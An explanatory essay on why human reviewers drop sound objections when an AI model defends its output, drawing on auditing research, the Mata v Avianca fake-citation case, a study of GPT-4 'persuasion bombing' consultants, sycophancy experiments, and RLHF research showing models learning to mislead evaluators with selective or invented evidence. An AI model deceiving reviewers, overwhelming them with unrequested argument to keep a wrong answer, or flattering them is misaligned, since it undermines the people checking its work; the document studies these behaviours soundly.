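# Why human reviewers back down when an AI model argues for its own output

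## The problem and why auditing is a useful comparison

Organisations that use large language models (AI systems that write text, such as ChatGPT) often have a human reviewer check the output before anyone relies on it. The reviewer can accept, correct or reject it. Reviewers miss some errors, but they also sometimes find a real one, point it out, and then accept the output anyway after reading the model's defence of it. Psychologists and computer scientists now study this behaviour in experiments. Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem since at least the early 1990s, because auditors, who check companies' accounts, also ask for corrections and then drop some of them after the company argues back.

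One well-documented case is a New York lawsuit in which Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight, according to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). Schwartz, a lawyer on Mata's side, used ChatGPT for research, and it gave him court decisions that did not exist. He testified that he looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and "couldn't find it", in a passage of the ruling reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* reports that he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and what the source was. ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was in two standard legal databases, as the law firm Proskauer recounts. The lawyers submitted the invented opinion to the court, and the judge sanctioned them.

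Schwartz was right to doubt the case, since a search outside the conversation had failed to find it. Only ChatGPT's confident reply suggested that it was real. It isn't clear whether that reply convinced him or gave him an excuse to stop looking. The judge found that Schwartz had good reason to think the case did not exist and "consciously avoided confirming that fact", and that he had given conflicting accounts of his questions to ChatGPT.

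### What counts as a concession

A concession means dropping or shrinking an objection after the other side has argued. A reviewer who never noticed the error, or who approved the output without reading it properly, has not conceded. Researchers call such uncritical acceptance automation bias. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the tendency to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. The paper suggests that even highly trained judges may start out believing the model is competent, because they assume no one would pay them to evaluate it otherwise.

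That starting belief probably also makes it easier for reviewers to back down, because a reviewer who thinks the model usually knows better can explain any disagreement as their own mistake. Still, the failures need different remedies, because training people to spot errors does little for a reviewer who spotted the error and then backed down.

People who plan the use of AI at work easily overlook the possibility that reviewers will back down. In Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, the researcher Steven Randazzo recalls pharmaceutical executives who treated having a human checker as enough to neutralise the risk. Randazzo, who co-authored a study in which consultants challenged OpenAI's GPT-4, thinks the checker can end up either persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept. A persuaded reviewer believes something false and would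 defend it to a colleague, while a worn-down reviewer may still think the output is wrong but has stopped objecting, which more time or a second signature might fix.

Reviewers often raise mistaken objections, and they should concede when the model is right and explains why. But a good explanation of a wrong answer can look much like a good explanation of a right one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer two-option questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and then discuss some of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its record so far gave no clue to whether it was right. In these conversations, participants switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it argued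 for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one.

So the argument swayed people who were right nearly as often as people who were wrong. The percentages are probably a poor guide to what happens at work, because the participants were defending their own quiz answers, earned nothing extra for accuracy, and faced an opponent instructed to win.

### A worked example

The following invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between the two effects of a model's defence. A model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer objects to 60 of the wrong outputs and, mistakenly, to 90 of the 900 correct ones. If every objection stands, the reviewer misses 40 errors and sends back 90 correct outputs.

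Now the model answers each objection. The reviewer drops 24 of the 60 sound objections and 63 of the 90 mistaken ones, so the number of missed errors rises from 40 to 64 and the number of needless rejections falls from 90 to 27. The table compares this with some other ways of treating the defence.

| How the reviewer treats the defence | Errors passed | Needless rejections | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
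| Ignores it | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Concedes as in the example | 64 | 27 | 91 |
| Always concedes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Concedes only when the objection was mistaken | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The defence improves the reviewer's overall accuracy, reducing total mistakes from 130 to 91, but it makes the approved outputs less reliable for the people who use them. The share of approved outputs that are wrong rises from 4.7% (40 of 850) to 6.8% (64 of 937).

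Which view is right depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. With the defence, reviewers pass 24 more errors and make 63 fewer needless rejections, so it does net harm if a passed error is more than about 2.6 times (63/24) as bad as a needless rejection. An error in a newsletter headline may well be less serious than that. An error in a drug dose in a patient summary is far more serious, because it may injure someone, while a needless rejection adds some minutes of work.

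In general, the break-even figure is *mM*/(*sS*), where *S* is the number of sound objections, *M* is the number of mistaken ones, and *s* and *m* are the shares of each that the reviewer drops. The defence does harm when letting one error pass is worse than making that many needless rejections. In the example, *s* is 40% and *m* is 70%, which again gives 63/24.

A reviewer who makes fewer mistaken objections gains less from hearing the model's defence. Suppose the reviewer had raised only 10 mistaken objections instead of 90 and conceded at the same rates. The defence would prevent 7 needless rejections but still let the same 24 errors through. It would then be worth hearing only if passing an error did less than about 0.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

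Poor selectivity also lowers the threshold at which the defence does more harm than good. Jones and colleagues measured persuasion rates of 71% against sound positions and 81% against mistaken ones. At those rates, the original 150 objections would shrink to about 34. Reviewers would pass about 83 of the 100 errors and still send back 17 good outputs. The defence would then do more harm than good if a passed error were more than 1.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

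Making reviewers more stubborn is a poor solution to this, as the top row of the table shows. A useful review procedure lowers *s* more than it lowers *m*. A procedure that makes reviewers less willing to drop any objection lowers both, and an experiment that counts only sound objections can't distinguish the two procedures.

### How an audit works

A company's managers prepare accounts of what it earned, owns and owes. Investors and lenders rely on those figures, and the managers often have reasons to want them to look good. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, therefore examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them. The company pays the auditor and hopes for an "unqualified" opinion, which is one without reservations.

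When auditors find something they think is wrong, they ask for a correction, called a proposed adjustment. Suppose a company reports a profit of 50 million, assuming that customers will pay all their outstanding bills. The auditor thinks 4 million of those bills will never be paid and proposes cutting profit by that amount. The finance chief replies that the customers are slow to pay but financially sound. The company may accept the cut, the two sides may settle on 2 million, or the auditor may drop the request, making the correction a waived adjustment.

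Auditors have an accepted reason to let many corrections go, which is that the misstatement isn't material. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. If an auditor sets the line for a company at 3 million, an error of 100,000 can stay. *Client Characteristics and the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors* (Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez, 2007) cites guidance from nine accounting firms that treats anything under 20% of the materiality line, or 600,000 for this company, as inconsequential unless something other than its size makes it matter. Under the US rules the paper describes, auditors must report uncorrected errors above the inconsequential level to the audit committee, a group of company directors who oversee the audit. Auditors therefore keep lists of the objections they dropped, and researchers have used these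 lists to count dropped objections. Hardly anyone keeps a comparable list for people who review AI output.

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committees of US listed companies, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited, have had the formal power to hire and dismiss the auditor. The change seems to have reduced managers' influence less than it might have. Partners at large accounting firms told Hatfield and colleagues that management still played a significant part in evaluating the auditor and recommending whether to keep the firm. Hatfield and colleagues also cite a 2004 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, which found that finance chiefs and controllers had more influence than the audit committee over the auditor's pay and retention.

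Individual auditors also face pressure. According to McCracken, Salterio and Gibbins, the partner in charge of an audit is also responsible for keeping the client's managers "happy". They report that audit firms appear to take partners off an engagement when the client's finance chief considers the relationship poor, whatever the reason. A partner could therefore lose the client for insisting on an unwelcome correction, as well as for being rude.

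### Accounts as the outcome of a negotiation

A company's accounts formally belong to its management. Antle and Nalebuff (1991), in *Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations*, argued that they could better be seen as the joint work of management and auditor, because the published figures depend on how the two sides bargain. Their paper is a mathematical model, not a study of real audits, and its results depend on how bad it assumes each kind of error to be. It treats overstating and understating a company's position as equally bad, and concludes that auditors never issue a conservative report, meaning one that leans towards the lower figures. *An Extension of Antle and Nalebuff's Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations* drops the assumption that the two errors are equally bad. In the worked example above, we must likewise decide how bad each kind of mistake is before we can judge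 whether giving way does harm.

Surveys suggest that the bargaining is routine. Gibbins, Salterio and Webb (2001), in *Evidence About Auditor–Client Management Negotiation Concerning Client’s Financial Reporting*, asked 93 experienced audit partners to describe a real negotiation of their choosing. Hatfield and colleagues report that 67% of the partners negotiated with more than half of their clients, and all of them negotiated with some. The partners regarded negotiation as a frequent and vital part of the job and part of their service to the client.

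Partners in the survey chose which negotiation to describe, so they may have passed over embarrassing ones. In *Behind the audit report*, Beattie, Fearnley and Brandt (2000) questioned both sides in Britain, asking 300 finance directors and 307 audit partners about 46 issues over three years. They asked separately how often each issue was discussed, how often it led to negotiation and how often it changed the accounts. Studies of AI review would benefit from the same separation, because a long exchange about an error can easily be mistaken for a correction of it.

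### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both auditing and AI review, whoever produced the work defends it to the person who has to approve it, and usually has more to say. A finance chief knows the company's customers and contracts better than an auditor does. A model has read more than its reviewer and can produce an argument faster than any person can. In the one experiment by Jones and colleagues that pitted models against human persuaders, both sent messages about every half minute, but the models' messages were around four times as long. The party defending the work is also often right, so auditors and reviewers both need to drop their bad objections and keep their good ones.

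Auditing differs from reviewing a model's output in that auditors can bargain with managers. Hatfield and colleagues studied a tactic in which the auditor shows management several trivial errors and then waives them, so that management feels some obligation to accept the correction that matters. Waiving errors for this purpose is not a sign of weakness. A reviewer has nothing to trade with a model, and dropping one objection doesn't make the model more likely to accept the next.

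Models also give in, sometimes when they should not. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, which includes withdrawing a correct answer when challenged. A reviewer's mistaken objection can therefore lead a sycophantic model to ruin a good output, and the reviewer may never learn that the original was good. A finance chief, by contrast, has good reason to resist an auditor's objection when their profit figure is at stake.

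The largest difference is that an audit client has power over the auditor, while a model cannot dismiss its reviewer, pay the reviewer's fee or complain to the reviewer's boss. If auditors gave way only because clients pay them, we could learn little from the comparison about the force of a model's arguments. Experiments on auditors can separate these influences by varying the client's importance while keeping the argument the same, or the reverse. The effect of the argument is the part most likely to carry over to AI. How often auditors concede is less likely to carry over, because they face more pressure than most reviewers but also have professional standards and an audit committee behind them, and a contractor checking AI summaries at home usually has neither.

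Reviewers still face financial pressure and the threat of dismissal from their employer, who pays them, has usually paid for the model as well, and may want the work approved quickly. If a manager counts approvals per hour, every objection that turns into a long argument lowers the reviewer's count, even when the objection is right.

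## Consultants who challenged GPT-4's advice, and whether newer models argue back

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which Randazzo co-authored, examines how GPT-4 responded when consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned its advice. It often responded with more arguments for the same advice, a pattern the researchers called "persuasion bombing".

### The brand task

The conversations come from an experiment at BCG in May and June 2023. The firm's global chief executive invited consultants to take part, and 758 did. They had good reason to take it seriously, because full participation counted towards their annual bonus and the committee overseeing their careers learned who had done especially well. The researchers chose a business case because they expected GPT-4 to handle it badly, and gave it to 373 of the consultants.

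The case concerned Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with one brand for men, one for women and one for children. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words, saying which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet looked sufficient. Someone who gave GPT-4 the figures and asked for a recommendation could easily get a tidy analysis in favour of the wrong brand.

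Some of the consultants who used GPT-4 questioned its answers by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing. The researchers read the logs and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

### How GPT-4 defended its answer

Walsh describes three stages. At the first challenge, GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of effort and transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, GPT-4 used a wider range of appeals at once, and the exchange began to resemble a sales pitch.

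In an invented example, a consultant objects that the recommended brand grew only because it opened new shops. GPT-4 replies with a table of growth rates and market shares that the consultant didn't ask for. The consultant repeats the objection, and GPT-4 apologises for being unclear, praises the consultant's attention to detail and recommends the same brand. When the consultant objects a third time, GPT-4 recalculates the growth figures step by step, calls the new shops a sign of strength and writes about what "we" have now established. It never works out how much the brand would have grown without the new shops.

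The researchers sorted the tactics using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility presented GPT-4 as a reliable analyst. It showed its calculations, apologised for errors while treating them as minor, or shifted the blame to the consultant, as when it apologised for "the confusion" and added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic included comparisons between the brands and precise-looking figures that sometimes had weak support. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant ("You are correct in your assessment") and calling the work a partnership.

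Some of these replies may have been appropriate. If the consultant had forgotten to supply the financial data, GPT-4 was right to mention it. A fair answer and an evasion may use the same words, so a list of tactics can't separate them. Someone has to check each reply against the case.

The amount of information may well have swayed the consultants more than the flattery did. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports on a study of nearly 77,000 British participants, in which large amounts of information made models persuasive even when some of it was untrue, while personalisation and psychological tricks mattered less. Consultants defending their own analysis might react differently from people chatting about public issues. But information is harder for a reviewer to dismiss than flattery, because checking ten new figures takes time and one of them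 might be relevant. According to the publisher's summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' own article for managers, unrequested data and analyses could overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgement.

### How many consultants challenged it

Accounts of the study give different numbers. Walsh reports 4,339 logged prompts and 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, gives 244 consultants. The training company Skills4Good AI repeats the 244 and adds that there were 132 validation attempts.

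These numbers are consistent if 244 consultants used GPT-4 for the brand task and 72 of them challenged it, 132 times in all. This is an inference, but the group sizes and the number of prompts support it. Two of the three groups that did the brand task had GPT-4, and two thirds of 373 is about 249, close to 244. If the 72 had written all 4,339 prompts, they would have averaged about 60 each in at most an hour, with hardly any time to read the replies. The average among 244 people is about 18.

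If this is right, about 70% of the consultants who had GPT-4 never challenged it in a way the researchers counted. Some of them may have checked its answer outside the chat, and the rest presumably accepted it or saw no problem. Training people to resist a model's defence of its answer would not have helped consultants who never prompted one.

The 72 consultants who challenged GPT-4 averaged fewer than two attempts each. If each attempt was a single challenge, at most 30 of them could have made three or more. The evidence for the third stage of escalation therefore comes from a minority of this small group.

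### What the study leaves open

The researchers studied GPT-4's replies more closely than the consultants' decisions. Walsh doesn't report how often consultants dropped a sound objection, which is the figure someone designing a review procedure would most want. GPT-4 kept arguing, but we can't tell from the prompts alone how many of the 72 consultants backed down.

The study also has no comparison group, such as conversations in which GPT-4's recommendation was right and the consultant's objection was mistaken. If GPT-4 argued just as hard in those conversations, a reviewer couldn't use the intensity of its defence to judge whether it was right. Another useful comparison would be with consultants who asked neutral follow-up questions, because replies might become longer and more elaborate as any conversation goes on, even without objections.

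Many consultants also asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions. A model that gives reasons when asked to justify its answer is doing what the user asked, so its arguments are weak evidence that it tends to resist correction. Asking for a justification is also a poor way to check an answer, because it asks for only one side of the case. A consultant who asked for the best case against the recommendation might have received an equally confident argument for another brand.

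Skills4Good AI claims that challenges led to escalation "without exception" in all 132 attempts. Walsh says only that GPT-4 "often" responded this way. Walsh's claim is safer, especially because Skills4Good AI sells courses in checking AI output.

### Was there a correct answer?

Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, called the study's Aristotelian categories dated and pointed out that the researchers had tested a model from 2023. He also doubted that the business case had a "correct" answer, and said that a business student might defend their own approach against a professor's judgement just as GPT-4 did. If he is right about the answer, the exchanges were ordinary disagreements between analysts, and nobody can say that the consultants should have held firm.

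The original experiment did score the recommendations as right or wrong. BCG consultants and GPT-4 each graded the notes and agreed in more than 95% of cases, and an independent human grader decided the rest. But two graders can apply a bad answer key consistently, so the results from consultants who worked without AI are better evidence. More than four in five of them chose the brand that the researchers considered correct, while guessing among three brands would have succeeded only a third of the time. Downes's objection therefore looks weak on the choice of brand.

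It is stronger for the individual challenges. The notes also had to suggest ways to improve the chosen brand, a task with no single right answer. A consultant might have challenged one of those suggestions, a growth figure, or the choice of brand. The score rates only the final note, so it doesn't show which of the 132 challenges were sound.

Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand than those without it. This gap doesn't measure the effect of persuasion bombing alone, because it includes everyone who copied a wrong recommendation without questioning it. If only 72 of 244 consultants challenged GPT-4, uncritical acceptance could easily account for most of the gap.

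Downes is also right that the model is old. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model when the consultants used it, but companies have since replaced it several times. A new experiment would have to test whether a current model would defend the wrong brand in the same way.

### Models that give way

Researchers who challenge models on questions with known answers have often found that the models give in, which is the opposite of persuasion bombing. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) describes two earlier results. In Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment, just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often failed to defend a correct answer against invalid arguments.

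Those experiments used models from roughly the same period as the consultants' GPT-4, so model generation is probably not the only reason some models kept their answers and others changed them. The tasks also differ a great deal. On a quiz question, a model has little to say beyond its answer, so it must either keep the answer or change it. A business recommendation comes with dozens of supporting claims, so the model can admit that one was wrong and replace it without changing the recommendation.

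Even on quiz questions, a model can apologise without changing its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested four small open models by telling them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" OLMo-2 7B began about 80% of its replies with an apology or a concession such as "You're right". Yet on exam questions in many subjects, it gave up only 20% of its right answers and corrected 34% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 similarly apologised to the consultants and kept its recommendation. A reviewer who reads the first line of such a reply may think the matter is settled, but has to check the revised output to see whether the answer changed.

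### How the length of the reply changes the result

Lee wanted to know whether challenging a model does more harm than good, so he or she counted how often models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. Each model answered a four-option multiple-choice question, received the challenge, wrote a free reply and then gave a final answer.

The main variable was the maximum reply length, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The limit was 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, in most of the short runs and 1,024 tokens in the long runs. The table gives results for general exam questions (MMLU) and school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

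| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
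| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, general | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, general | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

Challenging the Qwen models clearly improved accuracy when their replies were long, but left it about the same or slightly worse when replies were short. Nearly all of the difference comes from the models correcting far more wrong answers when they had room to work through the problem again. They didn't become much better at keeping right answers, and Qwen3-4B abandoned more of them on the general questions.

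Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model's first answer was right. If *a* is the share of first answers that were right, *k* the share of right answers abandoned and *c* the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Qwen3-4B's first answer was right on 66% of the general questions. Out of 1,000 such questions, it would correct 147 of its 340 wrong answers and abandon 90 of its 660 right ones, for a net gain of 57 right answers.

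Setting the formula to zero gives a break-even accuracy of *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% in this case. If the model's first answers are right more often than that, a bare challenge turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, assuming *c* and *k* stay the same. For example, OLMo-2 7B first answered 76.6% of the science questions correctly, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points after the challenge, though that drop is small enough to be chance. Still, asking "are you sure?" about every answer becomes riskier as a model's first answers improve, unless its response to challenges improves too.

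Lee tried to make Qwen3-4B firmer by instructing it not to change its answer without a reason, but this made no measurable difference. Altering the model's internal activity while it processed the challenge stopped it from abandoning right answers. It also reduced the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy didn't change. As with human reviewers, making the model more stubborn protects its mistakes along with its correct answers. Lee ran this test without letting the model reason before its final answer, so a method that protects only right answers may still be possible when the model can reason first.

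### What happens when the user names the answer

Tran reached a more discouraging result about challenges that offer no alternative answer. Tran asked models short factual questions and then sent one of several follow-up messages. Some asked for the answer again, some said it was wrong, and some supplied an alternative, which could be right or wrong. The models changed their answers mainly when given an alternative. Plausible wrong alternatives made them abandon right answers, much as correct alternatives made them abandon wrong ones. Saying "I think that's wrong" without an alternative made the models waver on right answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones.

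Tran then took 81 questions that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, still got wrong after the user asked again. Asking repeatedly, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user stated the correct answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the wording.

Lee and Tran seem to disagree about whether a bare challenge can correct a model, but differences between their tests could explain this. Tran's follow-ups asked for brief answers, and Lee found that short replies suppress correction. Tran's 81 questions were also the hard cases, since the model had already failed to fix them once. Lee's questions had four options, so a model that gives up a wrong option and picks another at random will be right a third of the time, but guessing gives no similar help to a model that has misremembered a name.

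For a reviewer, the difference between the two kinds of question matters more than the average. A challenge can help when the model has made a reasoning error that it can find by working through the problem again, but if the model lacks the relevant fact, asking again doesn't supply it. Schwartz asked the second kind of question when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. To check the case through the chat alone, he would have needed the information he was asking ChatGPT for.

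A model will probably adopt whatever answer the reviewer names, whether it is right or wrong. So a model's agreement with a correction is very weak evidence that the correction was right.

### Whether larger models hold up better

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) compared eight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 568 trivia questions. After each answer, the user simply doubted it, cited an expert or source, expressed distress or disappointment, or mentioned what other people thought. Each of these four objections came in five wordings so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrase.

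The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, lost five right answers for every wrong one it corrected. The largest, with 14 billion, lost only 0.7 right answers per correction. In the Llama family, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 1.0 as the models grew from one billion to eight billion parameters. Aamir and Bin Adil had wrongly predicted that objections would do net damage at every size. Replies were limited to 150 tokens, so if Lee is right about length, the models might have done better with more room.

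Earlier work by Perez and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, which Tran cites, seems to point the other way, since it found that larger models were more sycophantic. But much of that work measured how readily models adopt a view the user states, while Aamir and Bin Adil compared the right answers models gave up with the wrong ones they corrected. A larger model could be more likely to agree with people and also better at noticing its own mistakes when questioned.

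We can learn little from these experiments about the models that most professionals now use. Lee's models have at most 8 billion parameters and Aamir and Bin Adil's at most 14 billion, while the leading commercial systems are far larger and can reason at length before replying. The trend suggests that a bare challenge should do such models less harm. But we can't infer whether they would argue for a wrong business recommendation, because these experiments used short questions and gave the models little to defend. Someone could test this by repeating the Kleding task with a current model and varying whether its first recommendation was right.

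### How training can reward being convincing

Lifshitz, who co-wrote the consultant study, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 follow a logic "designed for adoption and stickiness". Chat logs can't show what a model's developers intended. There is a simpler explanation that doesn't assume anyone wanted a persuasive model.

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the kinds they approved more likely. This works well when the judges can recognise a good answer, but a wrong answer that convinces them earns the same reward as a right one. Training can therefore improve the model's presentation without improving its accuracy.

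In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. After the training, people approved more of the outputs, although the models had become no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 points on the programs.

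The researchers also found that, after training, the models defended wrong answers in the question task with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. In the programming task, the models wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests, and their code was harder to read. These features helped win approval, which the training rewarded, though nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone.

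The study by Wen and colleagues supports part of the explanation for persuasion bombing. It shows that training on approval can make a model's first answer harder to fault. But the evaluators judged finished outputs and didn't argue with the model, so we can't tell whether the same training helps a model defend its answer after someone has found a real error. Wen and colleagues also used small models, and developers have changed their training methods since.

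The same kind of training may also cause sycophancy. Tran, and Aamir and Bin Adil, cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who traced sycophancy partly to human judges preferring answers that agreed with them. A model trained on approval could therefore learn to agree with a user who has stated an answer and to reassure a user who has only expressed doubt. That would explain much of how GPT-4 responded to the consultants, agreeing with them and apologizing without changing its recommendation. This is a guess, because nobody can rerun the consultants' conversations with a version of GPT-4 that was trained differently.

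### Using another model as the judge

The consultant study recommends that people check facts outside the chat and ask for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives. It also recommends "judge agents", models that criticise other models' outputs, though it didn't test them. Walsh describes these as running alongside the main system, so that an organisation doesn't depend on a person's occasional questioning.

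A judge agent may be even more willing than a person to drop an objection, even though it doesn't get tired or worry about keeping a manager waiting. Kim and Khashabi examined this in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) by presenting the same disagreement to models in different ways. In one version, a user replied to the model's answer with a counterargument. In another, the model saw both positions side by side and had to judge between them. Models were more likely to endorse the counterargument when it came as a user's reply.

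The arguments were the same, so this extra willingness to agree came from the form of the conversation. Models were also more likely to give way when the user's reply included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback swayed them more than formal criticism did, even when the casual feedback gave no justification. A judge agent that raises an objection is poorly placed to maintain it after another model responds with a long, reasoned defence.

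An organisation can avoid some of this by giving the original output, the objection and the defence to a fresh copy of the judge that took no part in the argument, and asking it which side is right. The brand experiment offers a small encouraging example. GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time when it graded finished notes, although it had defended wrong recommendations when consultants challenged it in the chat. But it was comparing the notes with a known correct answer, which is much easier than finding an error without one.

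Even then, judges make mistakes without anyone pressing them. Aamir and Bin Adil used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the trivia replies, and one of them regraded 200 by hand. The model and the human agreed on 81%. Of the 73 replies that the human marked wrong, the model passed six. Of the 92 that the human marked right, it marked 14 wrong. This judge would have caught most of the errors, but it would also have objected to a fair number of correct replies, and the questions were simpler than most professional work.

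The choice of judge matters too. When Tran put the 81 persistent questions to the same model in a new chat, it failed again on every one. A judge built from the same model as the system it checks would probably share many of its blind spots. Letting the model decline to answer was somewhat more useful. It declined 94% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but also 62% of those it would have got right. This could be a crude way to choose which outputs a person should look up, though they would also have to look up most of the correct ones.

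Outside evidence helped more, provided it contained the correct answer. Tran gave models a sentence retrieved by a search program. When the sentence contained the answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors. When it didn't, they corrected few of them, and in the worst case a model abandoned 70% of its correct answers. A judge agent with a search tool could therefore introduce many errors by presenting a source that is merely on the same topic. Someone still has to check whether the source answers the question, and a judge that lacks the answer can't do this reliably either.

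## Experiments in which a model talks people out of correct answers

The BCG chat logs can't show how often a model's arguments make people drop a sound objection. To measure that, researchers need questions with known answers and a record of what people believe before and after the model argues. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments this way. In the third, they picked questions that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence. After a short conversation with a model that argued for the wrong answer, 42% of participants switched to it.

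### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each and rated their confidence in every answer from 0% to 100%. Many were puzzles on which intuition misleads people. In one, someone in a canoe in a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants had to say what happens to the pool's water level. The level falls, but only 19% of students in a trial run got this right. In the first two experiments, participants answered 49% of the questions correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing.

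The researchers then chose five of the questions for each participant to discuss by text message with "an advisor". Conversations could last up to five minutes, but those in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes and about six messages, counting both sides. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played the advisor in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned the model one of the two answers and told it to win the participant over, lying if that helped. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct, and they were not allowed to look anything up. After each conversation, the participant answered the question again.

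The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the experiment and the participant, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so accurate advisors didn't agree with participants more often than inaccurate ones. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, which let the researchers test how much its record mattered. Some participants also learned the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback).

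One of the two measures Jones and colleagues used was persuader success, the share of conversations after which the participant chose the advisor's answer. Some unsure participants would change their answer without being persuaded, so the researchers compared this share with a chance level of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's initial confidence. Someone who is 20% confident would switch 40% of the time by chance, and someone who is 95% confident would switch 2.5% of the time.

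Confidence change also picks up people who waver without switching answers. It places each answer on a scale from −100 (certain that the advisor is wrong) to +100 (certain that the advisor is right) and halves the difference between the starting and final positions. A participant who starts out 90% confident in the right answer and ends up 60% confident in the advisor's wrong one has moved from −90 to +60, a change of 75 points. A participant who keeps the right answer but drops from 90% to 50% confidence has changed by 20 points. The first measure counts that second participant as unpersuaded, although another round of argument might well get them to switch.

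### Answers people were unsure about

In Experiments 1 and 2, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence, just over 20% on average. In Experiment 1, where participants received feedback, an advisor that had always been right persuaded them over 95% of the time, one that had been right half the time 80%, and one that had always been wrong 61%. Their confidence changed by 48, 30 and 19 points respectively.

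The chance level here was about 40%, so the advisor still had some influence even after being wrong four times in a row. Participants knew it was poor and rated their willingness to rely on it at 2.5 out of 7 on average. People who have little idea of the answer may follow advice they distrust because they have no better information.

Without feedback, in Experiment 2, the advisor's record made no difference. The three success rates were 90%, 88% and 89%.

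Reviewers with a sound objection often have more than a hunch, though, so these two experiments apply more to reviewers who feel vaguely uneasy about an output than to those who have found a definite error.

### People who were right and confident

Experiment 3 is closer to the second situation. The last question was the one each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some students discussed the question with it, while others saw only a one-line hint that the wrong option was correct. The conversation persuaded 42% of the first group and the hint persuaded 17% of the second, compared with a chance level of about 3%.

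The researchers also randomly varied whether the advisor had always been right or always wrong before, and whether students received feedback. The table shows the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

| Advisor's record | Feedback | Switched after conversation | Switched after hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
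| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

When students received feedback, the advisor with the good record persuaded them far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the advisor with the bad record persuaded them slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chance could explain the rate of persuasion only when students received feedback on the advisor with the bad record.

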